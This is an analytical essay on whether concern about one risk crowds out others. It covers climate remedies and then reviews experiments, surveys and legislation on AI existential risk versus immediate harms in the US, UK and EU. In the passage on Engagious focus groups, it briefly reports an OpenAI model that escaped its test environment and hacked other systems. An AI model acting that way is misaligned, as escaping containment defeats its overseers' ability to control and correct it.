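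Politicians have taken up remedies that require little of the fossil fuel industry. In *Carbon Removal*, a guest post from March 2020, McLaren included President Trump and other Republicans with histories of climate denial among the new enthusiasts for planting trees. But people who deny the problem would not have cut emissions much anyway, so we can learn little from their enthusiasm about whether tree planting displaced emissions cuts.

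On 28 October 2025, shortly before the UN climate conference in Brazil, Bill Gates published a memo, *A new approach for the world's climate strategy*, which urged governments to judge climate policy by human welfare even more than by temperatures or emissions. According to Smith (2025), in *Bill Gates says a 'doomsday' outlook on climate*, Gates argued that catastrophic talk was drawing resources away from work that would do more for people's lives. The memo therefore claimed that near-term emissions goals compete with health and development for money.

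Trump announced within days that he had won the "War on the Climate Change Hoax" and that Gates had admitted to being completely wrong. Gates called this "a gigantic misreading", as Axios' *Bill Gates defends contentious climate shift* (2025) reported, and said his own funding for both climate and health was rising. But he had cut funding for climate policy work earlier that year, which TIME gave as one reason for the impression that he had changed direction.

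Climate scientists accused Gates of inventing a conflict between climate action and foreign aid. He answered that aid budgets for poor countries often do force a choice between climate and health. The columnist Mark Gongloff (2025) called Gates a quiet quitter and complained that he was giving opponents of climate action arguments to use. The geographer Mike Hulme, however, wrote in *‘Three Tough Truths About Climate’* that he fully agreed with the memo and had made similar points for years. Diniar (2026) reported in *Bill Gates Tinjau Ulang Strategi Iklim, Desak Negara Kaya Buka Akses Energi* that in November 2026 Gates was still urging governments to put welfare and access to energy first.

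Gongloff was right that opponents would use the memo. But Trump was already calling climate change a hoax, so he did not need the memo to oppose mitigation. Evidence of displacement would be a government or donor that dropped plans to spend more on cutting emissions because of the memo. Gates himself takes moral hazard seriously. He funds solar geoengineering research, and he told Axios that he worried the technology could take away arguments for reducing emissions.

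### The reply from advocates of research

In Issues in Science and Technology, Bodansky and Parker answered such fears with two historical cases. In one, scientists proposed fertilizing the ocean with iron in 1988, and the idea looked like a complete solution to global warming. The oceanographer John Martin reportedly joked that half a tanker of iron would give him an ice age. Field experiments proved disappointing, and governments and funders turned to other kinds of carbon removal. If opponents had stopped the experiments, Bodansky and Parker argue, a government might later have used the method in desperation without knowing its faults.

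The case shows that research can end a false hope. The case is less informative about what happens when research finds that a remedy works, and that is when players in the 2026 climate game reduced their contributions. Bodansky and Parker acknowledge that research on particles in the stratosphere could turn out differently.

The other case is Britain. In 2009 the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, published a report on geoengineering that recommended £100 million for research. A parliamentary inquiry followed, and the government funded three projects on solar geoengineering. The projects ended in 2014 without renewal, even though a right-of-centre party that might have welcomed an alternative to regulation governed for most of the decade after the report. Emissions fell by more than 30 percent after 2009, and in 2019 Britain became the first major economy with a legally binding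 net-zero target.

Britain's record is good evidence that a government can study solar geoengineering without abandoning mitigation. It doesn't prove that the research had no effect, because nobody knows how fast emissions would have fallen without it, as Bodansky and Parker acknowledge. Britain's net-zero target depends on at least 70 million tonnes of carbon removal a year. Carbon removal is therefore more likely than solar geoengineering to have weakened British mitigation, if either has, because only carbon removal is in the government's plans.

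### An excuse or a cause

A government that already intends to delay may seek a remedy to justify the delay. Suppose five governments plan to cut emissions by 70 percent and five others plan to cut them by 40 percent. The second five then announce large carbon removal programmes to improve their reputations. Anyone comparing the ten would find that governments with removal programmes cut emissions by 30 percentage points less, even though the programmes had not changed any government's plans.

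The US Environmental Protection Agency's 1983 report, described earlier, may be a real example. The agency's pessimism about mitigation may have led it to favour adaptation, rather than the reverse. Peeters (2025), in *Doubling down on emissions reductions*, argues that ambitious mitigation threatens fossil fuel interests and the consumption of the rich, whereas adaptation, carbon removal and solar geoengineering largely do not. If that is right, the same interests would favour these remedies and resist mitigation, so the two positions would occur together whether or not one caused the other.

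An excuse can do damage even when the person using it had already decided to delay. If the five reluctant governments could not have pointed to carbon removal, their voters and courts might have forced them to cut 50 percent instead of 40. The excuse would then have reduced their cuts by 10 percentage points, which is a third of the gap in the simple comparison but still substantial. The climate negotiators who expected solar geoengineering to set back the Paris targets may have had this kind of pressure in mind.

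Sudden changes in how much removal a country can expect would be more informative than comparisons between countries. Finland had counted on its land and forests to absorb 22.7 million tonnes a year by 2035. It later lowered the forecast to 2.8 million, partly because of new methods for measuring emissions from drained peatland. Finland did not make this revision to excuse delay. If it now cuts emissions faster to make up the difference, the earlier forecast was probably slowing mitigation. If it delays or misses the target instead, the forecast will be a case of McLaren's substitution and failure.

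## Experiments and surveys on AI risk messages

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether people who read about human extinction care less about biased software or lost jobs, using three experiments with 10,800 people. The climate studies did not test this. The results make a large effect on the public's beliefs unlikely, although one experiment gives some support to the claim that extinction warnings distract from immediate harms.

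### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 other Americans in June. They randomly assigned people to a control group that read no headlines or to one of three groups that read five headlines, with the opening lines of the articles, about AI's existential risk, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT rewrote in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

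In February, participants rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that this "capability" question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be. In May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

| What people judged | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p |
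|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
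| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If the headlines had no effect, three or four of 69 tests would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance, so each result has to meet a stricter standard.

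The existential-risk headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. In February they also made it seem more capable of causing immediate harms, as affect generalization would predict. Reasoning rather than emotion could also explain this, since someone who has just read that machines may escape human control could conclude that AI is powerful, and therefore more capable of spreading misinformation or replacing workers. The effect on immediate harms was smaller in June and was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment, so the experiments are weak evidence for crowding in.

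### The fall in perceived impact

The May experiment produced the result that best supports the critics. After reading about existential risk, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The drop was clearly significant before the adjustment but narrowly missed significance after it. In June the rating rose by an estimated 0.11 points, and the reported p-value implies a 95 percent interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4.

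The June experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and its participants rated every statement about immediate harms, whereas those in May rated only one, picked at random. But it was not an exact repeat, since half of the participants in May were British and all of those in June were American. The two estimates are 0.53 points apart, which is more than chance would usually produce if the headlines had the same effect both times. Their simple average is a fall of about 0.15 points, too small to distinguish from no effect.

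Even the fall in May could reflect a change in how people used the scale rather than less concern about immediate harms. Someone who has just read about human extinction may reserve the top of the scale for it and give job loss a 7 instead of an 8, while still thinking job loss is just as bad as before. People in the same experiment also rated immediate harms as somewhat more likely, but that result was not statistically significant after the adjustment either.

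The article reports no equivalence test, but the June figures allow a rough substitute. On the ten-point scales, the intervals for the capability, likelihood and impact of immediate harms all exclude a fall of more than about 0.2 points. This is good evidence against a large effect among Americans who read a few headlines, but it does not quite justify the unqualified claim in the article's title. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich news release, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

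Hoes and Gilardi also report that people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and about equal in impact. They conclude that the public is mainly concerned about immediate harms. It is unsurprising that people rated these harms as more likely, because bias and misinformation are already here. A person can think extinction is unlikely within ten years and still want governments to prevent it.

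### Beliefs, worry and the missing comparison

These experiments measured what people thought AI might do, not how worried they were. The British panel survey during the pandemic had the same weakness. The experiments also could not detect a loss of attention like the fall in climate posts in 2020, because someone who reads extinction headlines might stop thinking about biased software until asked about it in a survey.

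The control group is another limitation. Critics fear that articles about extinction take the place of articles about bias, so the most relevant comparison is between people who read existential-risk headlines and people who read about immediate harms. The article plots average ratings for every group but gives estimated effects only for the existential-risk headlines, so it doesn't show how much less readers would worry about immediate harms if a newspaper ran the extinction story instead.

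For the same reason, it does not report the reverse effect, in which headlines about immediate harms might reduce concern about extinction. Campaigners who care most about extinction have as much reason to ask about this effect as their critics have to ask about the other. The two effects could also differ in size, because people may find it harder to ignore a harm they can already see around them than one they have to imagine.

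An argument longer than five headlines could have a stronger effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard. The speaker was Soares, who heads the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book under discussion, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent.

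People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them. The event had no control group, and its audience was already unusually alarmed. The survey shows that an hour of argument can change beliefs about extinction, but nobody asked the audience about bias, misinformation or jobs, so it doesn't show whether concern about other issues fell.

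*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from human-like AI, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's findings weigh against a simple version of the distraction claim as it applies to individuals. It describes the effect on regulators, funding and expertise as an open question.

### Support for policy and willingness to act

Hoes and Gilardi also asked whether people would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, and in May they added questions on AI governance and policies. The main article does not include these results, which would be a better guide to political consequences than beliefs are.

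A newer experiment shows how far policy views and action can diverge, although its messages were about jobs, not extinction. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in autumn 2024. Some read a statement by an invented politician about the economic effects of AI and automation, while a control group read none. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted higher productivity and promised to promote the technology. A balanced version combined the two.

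| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition on AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |

The pessimistic statement made people want more from politicians but did not make them more willing to sign a petition. The balanced statement also raised demand for intervention, but it reduced willingness to sign. Only about 3 percent of participants actually signed a petition on Change.org. A direct warning about jobs had no clear effect on signing, so if extinction headlines had no effect on it either, that would be weak evidence about what people want from governments.

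Support for redistribution, such as a higher minimum wage or a universal income, rose after all three statements, even the optimistic one. Any text about AI may remind people that it could affect their livelihoods. The control group in the headline experiments read nothing about AI, so a general reminder of AI could have hidden a slight distraction effect.

The effects on policy views also seem to have been brief. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, those who had read different statements no longer differed in their demand for intervention. These were only about a quarter of the original participants, and the US presidential election had taken place in between. Still, if the effect of a single warning fades this fast, any crowding out or crowding in from one article is unlikely to last. Years of repeated coverage may have a different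 effect, which experiments of this kind can't measure.

Warnings about when AI will arrive can also increase worry without significantly changing policy support. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that transformative AI would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. The nearer dates made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets.

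### Which message people find most compelling

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find which would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

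In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each person therefore saw each message a little more than three times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly.

Messages about jobs did best on average. Those about children also did well, and their results were the most consistent across messages. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A compelling message about jobs may therefore lead to fewer letters to politicians than you would expect from its score.

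With only three messages per theme, one poor message can also pull down a theme's average. A single line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality sharply lowered the average for mental health. Different extinction messages might have scored higher, but the theme did poorly across so many groups that better wording probably would not have put it first.

None of this shows that one message displaces another, just as a preference for sea walls does not show that sea walls weaken support for a carbon tax. To test for displacement, researchers would have to show the extinction message to a randomly chosen group and see whether that group wrote fewer letters about jobs than people who had not read the message.

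Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and campaign organisations and take the risk of extinction seriously. They recommend talking about jobs and children because they expect concern about these subjects to create demand for rules on AI, including rules against the gravest dangers. Their plan works only if concern spreads from immediate harms to existential risk, or if the public at least accepts measures against both. If people who become alarmed about jobs lose interest in preventing a loss of control, the campaign could fail in its main purpose even though its messages worked. Hoes and Gilardi's article does not cover this reverse effect, and a ranking of messages cannot reveal it.

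Campaigners may not have to choose between the themes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI. One message that worked with all the groups began with current problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with possible catastrophes. The groups did not seem to treat these dangers as competing concerns when a speaker presented them as one story. However, the firm specialises in messaging, and reactions in a focus group do not show what people will support later.

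The model's escape may also have made the 2024 experiments out of date. Headlines about a loss of control were mostly about the future then, whereas Engagious could point to an event that had already happened. Readers may now find such warnings more believable. That could make existential risk compete more strongly for attention, or it could blur the public's distinction between existential risk and immediate harms.

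### Ratings and forced choices

Concerns can appear to compete simply because people have to choose among them, as in the German donation experiment and the British question about the most important issue. When people rate each concern separately, all the ratings can rise at once.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used both kinds of question in one experiment. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and worked nationally or internationally. People chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

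When respondents chose between proposals, those that put safety first beat those that put innovation first by 12 percentage points, or roughly 56 to 44 percent. That was about four times the gap on either of the other two questions. Respondents were still willing to accept the innovation-first proposals, which they rated above the midpoint of the scale, as they did every other option that lost in the choices.

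The experiment covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and the preference for safety was about equally strong in all three. This gives no sign that people want safety only where the danger is most dramatic, but the experiment did not compare existential risk with immediate harms. People who considered AI risky favoured safety more strongly, so a message that changes how risky AI seems might also change which rules people prefer.

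Experts' views are similarly mixed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI over the next five years. They rated severity from 1 to 5, where 5 meant a catastrophe such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and chose the three risks that concerned them most.

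| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | Experts who put it in their top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | Not among the five most chosen |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Not among the five most chosen |

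The ratings make the experts look worried about nearly everything. The five risks with the highest severity differ by only 0.05 points, and the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The top-three choices make them look divided. Just over a quarter of the lists included weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5 percent of lists. Experts who left weapons off their lists may still have been concerned about them.

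The order changed as well. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth among the top concerns but twentieth in severity. The form of the question may not fully explain this difference, because the experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise but chose their top three from the full list. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that the experts may have cared about things the severity scale did not capture.

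Because each expert chose exactly three risks, the shares in the last column must add up to 300 percent across all 24. If an alarming incident led another 10 percent of experts to choose dangerous capabilities, the other risks would have to lose 10 percentage points between them, even if every expert remained just as worried about them. A researcher who relied on such lists would therefore find crowding out whether or not concern about the other risks had fallen. The Existential Risk Observatory tracks awareness with a similar question, which asks people to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The answers can show that more people think of AI, but fewer mentions of another danger would not show that people fear it less.

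A question that allows only one answer shows even less of what people worry about. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked what one thing worried them most. No worry dominated. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, misinformation had 8.8 percent and jobs had 7.1 percent. Bias, one of the immediate harms that critics mention most often, had 4.5 percent. Only 3 percent named existential risk, and a further 4 percent named problems of aligning or controlling AI, which were counted separately. O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3 percent figure as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term dangers. But anyone who dismisses extinction because so few researchers put it first would have to dismiss bias on nearly the same grounds.

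Researchers gave existential risk more weight when they were asked how likely it was. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5 percent, and the average was 16.2 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise that survey for treating researchers as forecasters. But the two results are compatible, since a researcher can think extinction has a 5 percent chance and still name misinformation as the greatest worry because it is happening now.

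Existential risk can also look popular because of the alternatives a survey offers. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely US voters in June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), and 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. These voters were choosing between approaches to regulation, so they did not have to weigh an off switch against help for people who lose their jobs. When Trippenbach and colleagues compared existential risk with such concerns, it came last. Voters may welcome a safeguard against a danger that would not move them to write a letter, so both results can be accurate.

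Ratings can mislead too, especially when researchers use them to compare different people. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) sorted US adults into four groups by their concerns about AI, and the group least concerned about AI also rated bad driving in their communities as less serious than the other groups did. Some people are calmer than others, so this does not show that worry about AI spreads to worry about traffic. An AI equivalent of the Norwegian panel survey would ask the same people to rate several harms separately, before and after a surge of news about extinction from AI.

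## The record of AI laws, funding and public attention

A legislature could neglect biased software even if people who read headlines about extinction still cared about it. In December 2023 Erich Grunewald, who worked in AI governance, checked the claim that existential risk distracts from immediate harms against laws, internet searches, social media followers and grants. Grunewald, who disclosed being closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics, found little sign that immediate harms had lost out since existential risk became news that spring. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues still relied on this review when they assessed the distraction claim in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025).

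### Laws, searches and grants in 2023

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, which suggests that talk of extinction had not pushed these harms aside. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called the order "quite comprehensive". At Britain's AI Safety Summit the next month, however, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald counted this as some evidence that existential risk was crowding out other concerns, but weaker than the order's evidence against it, because the organisers had explained that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with bias and misinformation.

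Grunewald then used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, holding general interest in AI constant. An estimate of −0.3 means that when searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the other topic fell by 0.3 standard deviations.

| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | 95% interval | Overall change after spring 2023 |
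|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender, a linguist critical of AI hype | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

The interval included zero for ten of the 14 topics. Of the other four estimates, two were negative and two were positive, so the searches show no general pattern of crowding out. Searches for copyright rose substantially overall, so if extinction talk held them back, other causes more than outweighed that effect.

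Grunewald conceded that the causal model was not accurate, because it ignored other events that probably affected both kinds of search. Suppose a lawsuit by novelists makes the news in a month when extinction gets little coverage. Searches for copyright would rise and searches for extinction would fall, and the model would show crowding out even though neither affected the other.

Follower counts and grants showed the same trend. Critics of AI companies seemed to gain Twitter followers faster during and after the coverage of extinction risk than before it, although people can follow an account without reading it. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave $1.33 million over three years, which raised the annual amount from about $114,000 to about $443,000. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200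 million for work on immediate harms.

Grunewald pointed out that foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so the 2023 awards rule out only an immediate collapse in funding. The awards also came from donors who already cared about immediate harms. These figures would not include a new donor who chose to fund work on extinction risk instead of bias.

The data on searches, followers and grants are now three years old, and political interest in existential risk has fallen since then. The 2026 study described at the start has more recent data on research, and it found that very few safety papers address catastrophic risk. The record of laws is much more complete.

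### California's laws on both kinds of risk

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. He argued that the vetoed bill could burden the state's AI companies and overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised models. In 2025 California passed both kinds of law within two weeks of each other.

The first, SB 53, covers companies that develop frontier models, the most advanced AI models. It requires these companies to publish a safety framework, protects employees who report serious dangers, and sets up a way to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, 2025). The second, SB 243, covers companion chatbots. Companies must tell users that they are talking to a machine, have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and remind minors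 to take breaks (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership*, 2025). Of the 16 technology bills listed in that announcement, only SB 53 was about frontier models.

SB 53 might still have used up political effort that other bills needed. Newsom vetoed several bills on immediate harms that autumn, including one requiring employers to disclose when they used automated systems to discipline or promote staff, and another that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that lacked strict safeguards. In *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed Or Vetoed in 2025*, Mithani (2025) reported that business groups and technology companies objected to these and other bills over costs to small firms, trade secrets, free speech and innovation. Technology lobbies also paid for a social media campaign against the children's bill.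 None of the objections Mithani reports mentions extinction, so lobbying explains the vetoes better than crowding out does.

SB 243 became weaker as it moved through the legislature, and two child safety groups withdrew their support. But the legislature returned to the subject in 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, describes a new law named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. It limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the law.

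Worker protections also returned. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists a ban on dismissing or disciplining workers based only on an AI system's output, and a requirement that developers of medical decision tools reduce predictable bias. Newsom signed these together with a law requiring gene synthesis companies to screen customers and their orders, to keep dangerous biological tools from people who might misuse them.

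California is good evidence that one legislature can deal with both kinds of risk, and that a law on frontier models need not end interest in regulating chatbots or AI in hiring. It cannot show that concern about existential risk helped the other bills, because the deaths of teenagers gave legislators a separate reason to act on chatbots.

### Britain's institute drops bias

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, when the risk of extinction from AI was prominent in the news. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and removed bias and freedom of speech from its focus.

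In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) listed what the institute would work on instead, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He still included the possibility that danger could come "from the models themselves" without any human attacker. Kyle said the technology department was already dealing with bias through other programmes. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was not convinced that the government still had a plan for dealing with bias.

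Of the cases here, this one looks most like crowding out, because a single institution kept working on loss of control and gave up bias. But the timing does not fit well. The government gave the institute both subjects when political interest in extinction was at its height, and dropped bias after that interest had faded. The new remit also covers fraud and child sexual abuse, which are immediate harms, so it separates security from fairness more than future harms from present ones.

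A change of government is a better explanation, but the dates fit the one in Washington better than the one in London. When Kyle changed the name, Labour had been in office for seven months and Donald Trump had been back in the White House for less than four weeks. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's language closely matched that of the new US administration. In the week of the name change, Britain had also joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. AI Now, a research institute critical of the industry, also pointed to the renamed institute's partnership with a defence laboratory and to AI companies' growing military business.

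The concerns of 2023 may still have had a delayed effect. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, told reporters that its focus had been on security from the start. If fear of extreme risks led the government to hire mainly security specialists, bias would have been the easiest subject to drop later. The budgets of the department's fairness programmes before and after 2025 would be a better measure of what was lost than the institute's name.

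### Europe's postponement and its new ban

The European Union's AI Act ranks uses of AI by risk and puts the most duties on uses it calls high-risk, such as screening job applicants. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment also banned "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

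Some of the details look like crowding out. The Act has separate rules for very large models that could pose a "systemic risk", and it identifies them partly by whether their training used more than a set amount of computation. Euronews (2025) quoted an industry group complaining that the Commission's proposal had not raised that threshold. The same proposal delayed protection for people whom a biased system might refuse a job or a loan.

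But the industry group wanted both sets of rules relaxed. It welcomed the delay and asked for more. Nobody involved seems to have argued that Europe should worry about extinction instead of discrimination. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) gave competitiveness and unfinished technical standards as the reasons. Arba Kokalari, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, described the delay to entrepreneurs as "pressing the pause button". The postponed duties also cover AI in critical infrastructure, where a failure could itself be a disaster.

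Pressure from business is well documented. The law firm Slaughter and May attributed the delay to intense lobbying and perceived pressure from the Trump administration, and Cyprus Mail (2025) reported similar opposition to Europe's other technology rules. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) traced the proposals to the positions of large technology companies. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, and a match between a company's wishes and a law does not prove that the company caused it. Still, the EU was also loosening rules in fields unrelated to AI. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, reports ten such packages since February 2025, including ones on farming and chemicals. A general push for deregulation explains all ten, including the only one that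 talk of extinction could explain.

The ban on nudification apps passed during this push. It protects identifiable victims, and few established companies depend on such apps for income. Rules on hiring software affect many more businesses. The cost to industry may therefore be a better predictor of which protections survive than whether the harm is immediate.

### A possible trade in Washington

Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, ending both its provisions on bias and those on dangerous models. Congress has since considered bills that would treat the two kinds of risk less equally. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 House draft that would suspend some state laws for three years. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the suspension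 would cover state laws on AI development, and the bill would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Labour unions and consumer advocates objected. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would let the federal government stop the release of dangerous models and override state AI laws.

A law of this kind could make the distraction claim concrete. Legislators who want oversight of the most powerful models might accept the loss of state protections to get it, without anyone caring less about bias. Companies that dislike following many different state laws would have a reason to offer this trade, so lobbying and crowding out are hard to separate here.

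Neither side was satisfied with the House draft, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A suspension of state laws on AI development might cover California's SB 53, which would remove some protection against existential risk as well. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) predicted that Congress would pass nothing on AI before the November elections except perhaps a weak measure on electricity costs.

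### Individual opinions and advocacy coalitions

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, used to accept the distraction argument. Responding to the headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, he publicly admitted that he had been wrong and said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished the version of the argument about individual opinions, which the experiments tested, from the version about the coalitions of advocates who influence policy, which no experiment on headlines can test.

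Narayanan thinks events have not supported the second version either. Since the 2023 executive order, AI safety groups and AI ethics groups have often benefited from each other, although they generally don't like working together.

People worried about different AI risks could help each other pass laws. Suppose a bill needs 51 votes out of 100. If 35 members want rules on biased software and 25 others want rules on frontier models, neither group can pass a bill alone. A bill with both sets of rules would get 60 votes, even if the two groups never meet or agree about anything else.

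A joint bill can also lose votes. Some people who worry about extinction believe that being associated with AI ethics has damaged their cause. They say that officials in the Trump administration and many members of Congress came to think "safety" meant campaigns about bias, and so stopped listening to warnings about loss of control. If 10 of the 25 members who want rules on frontier models reject anything that mentions bias, the joint bill gets 50 votes and fails.

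The British case gives this some support, since Kyle dropped bias and the word "safety" but kept the risk from the models themselves. Newsom's 2024 veto doesn't support it, because one of his objections was that the bill paid too little attention to smaller models, so a broader bill might have done better. Whether the association helps or hurts probably depends on who holds power, and a coalition that works in Sacramento could fail in Washington.

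### Harms that stay off the agenda

Other critics worry mainly about harms that never receive attention. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) argues that when governments sort risks into categories such as "unacceptable" and "minimal", the ranking reflects and reproduces existing power structures. Deciding which risks are serious is a value judgement, but advocates of these systems mostly do not acknowledge this.

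Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, apply a similar argument to poorer countries. They use the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term "hermeneutical injustice" for society's lack of a shared understanding of some important part of a group's experience because the group had little say in forming it. If rich countries write the rules for AI and others adopt them, the rules may miss harms that arise elsewhere. Gwagwa and Mollema cite African scholars who fear that chatbots with female personas could impose new expectations on women, much as colonial rule eroded women's rights.

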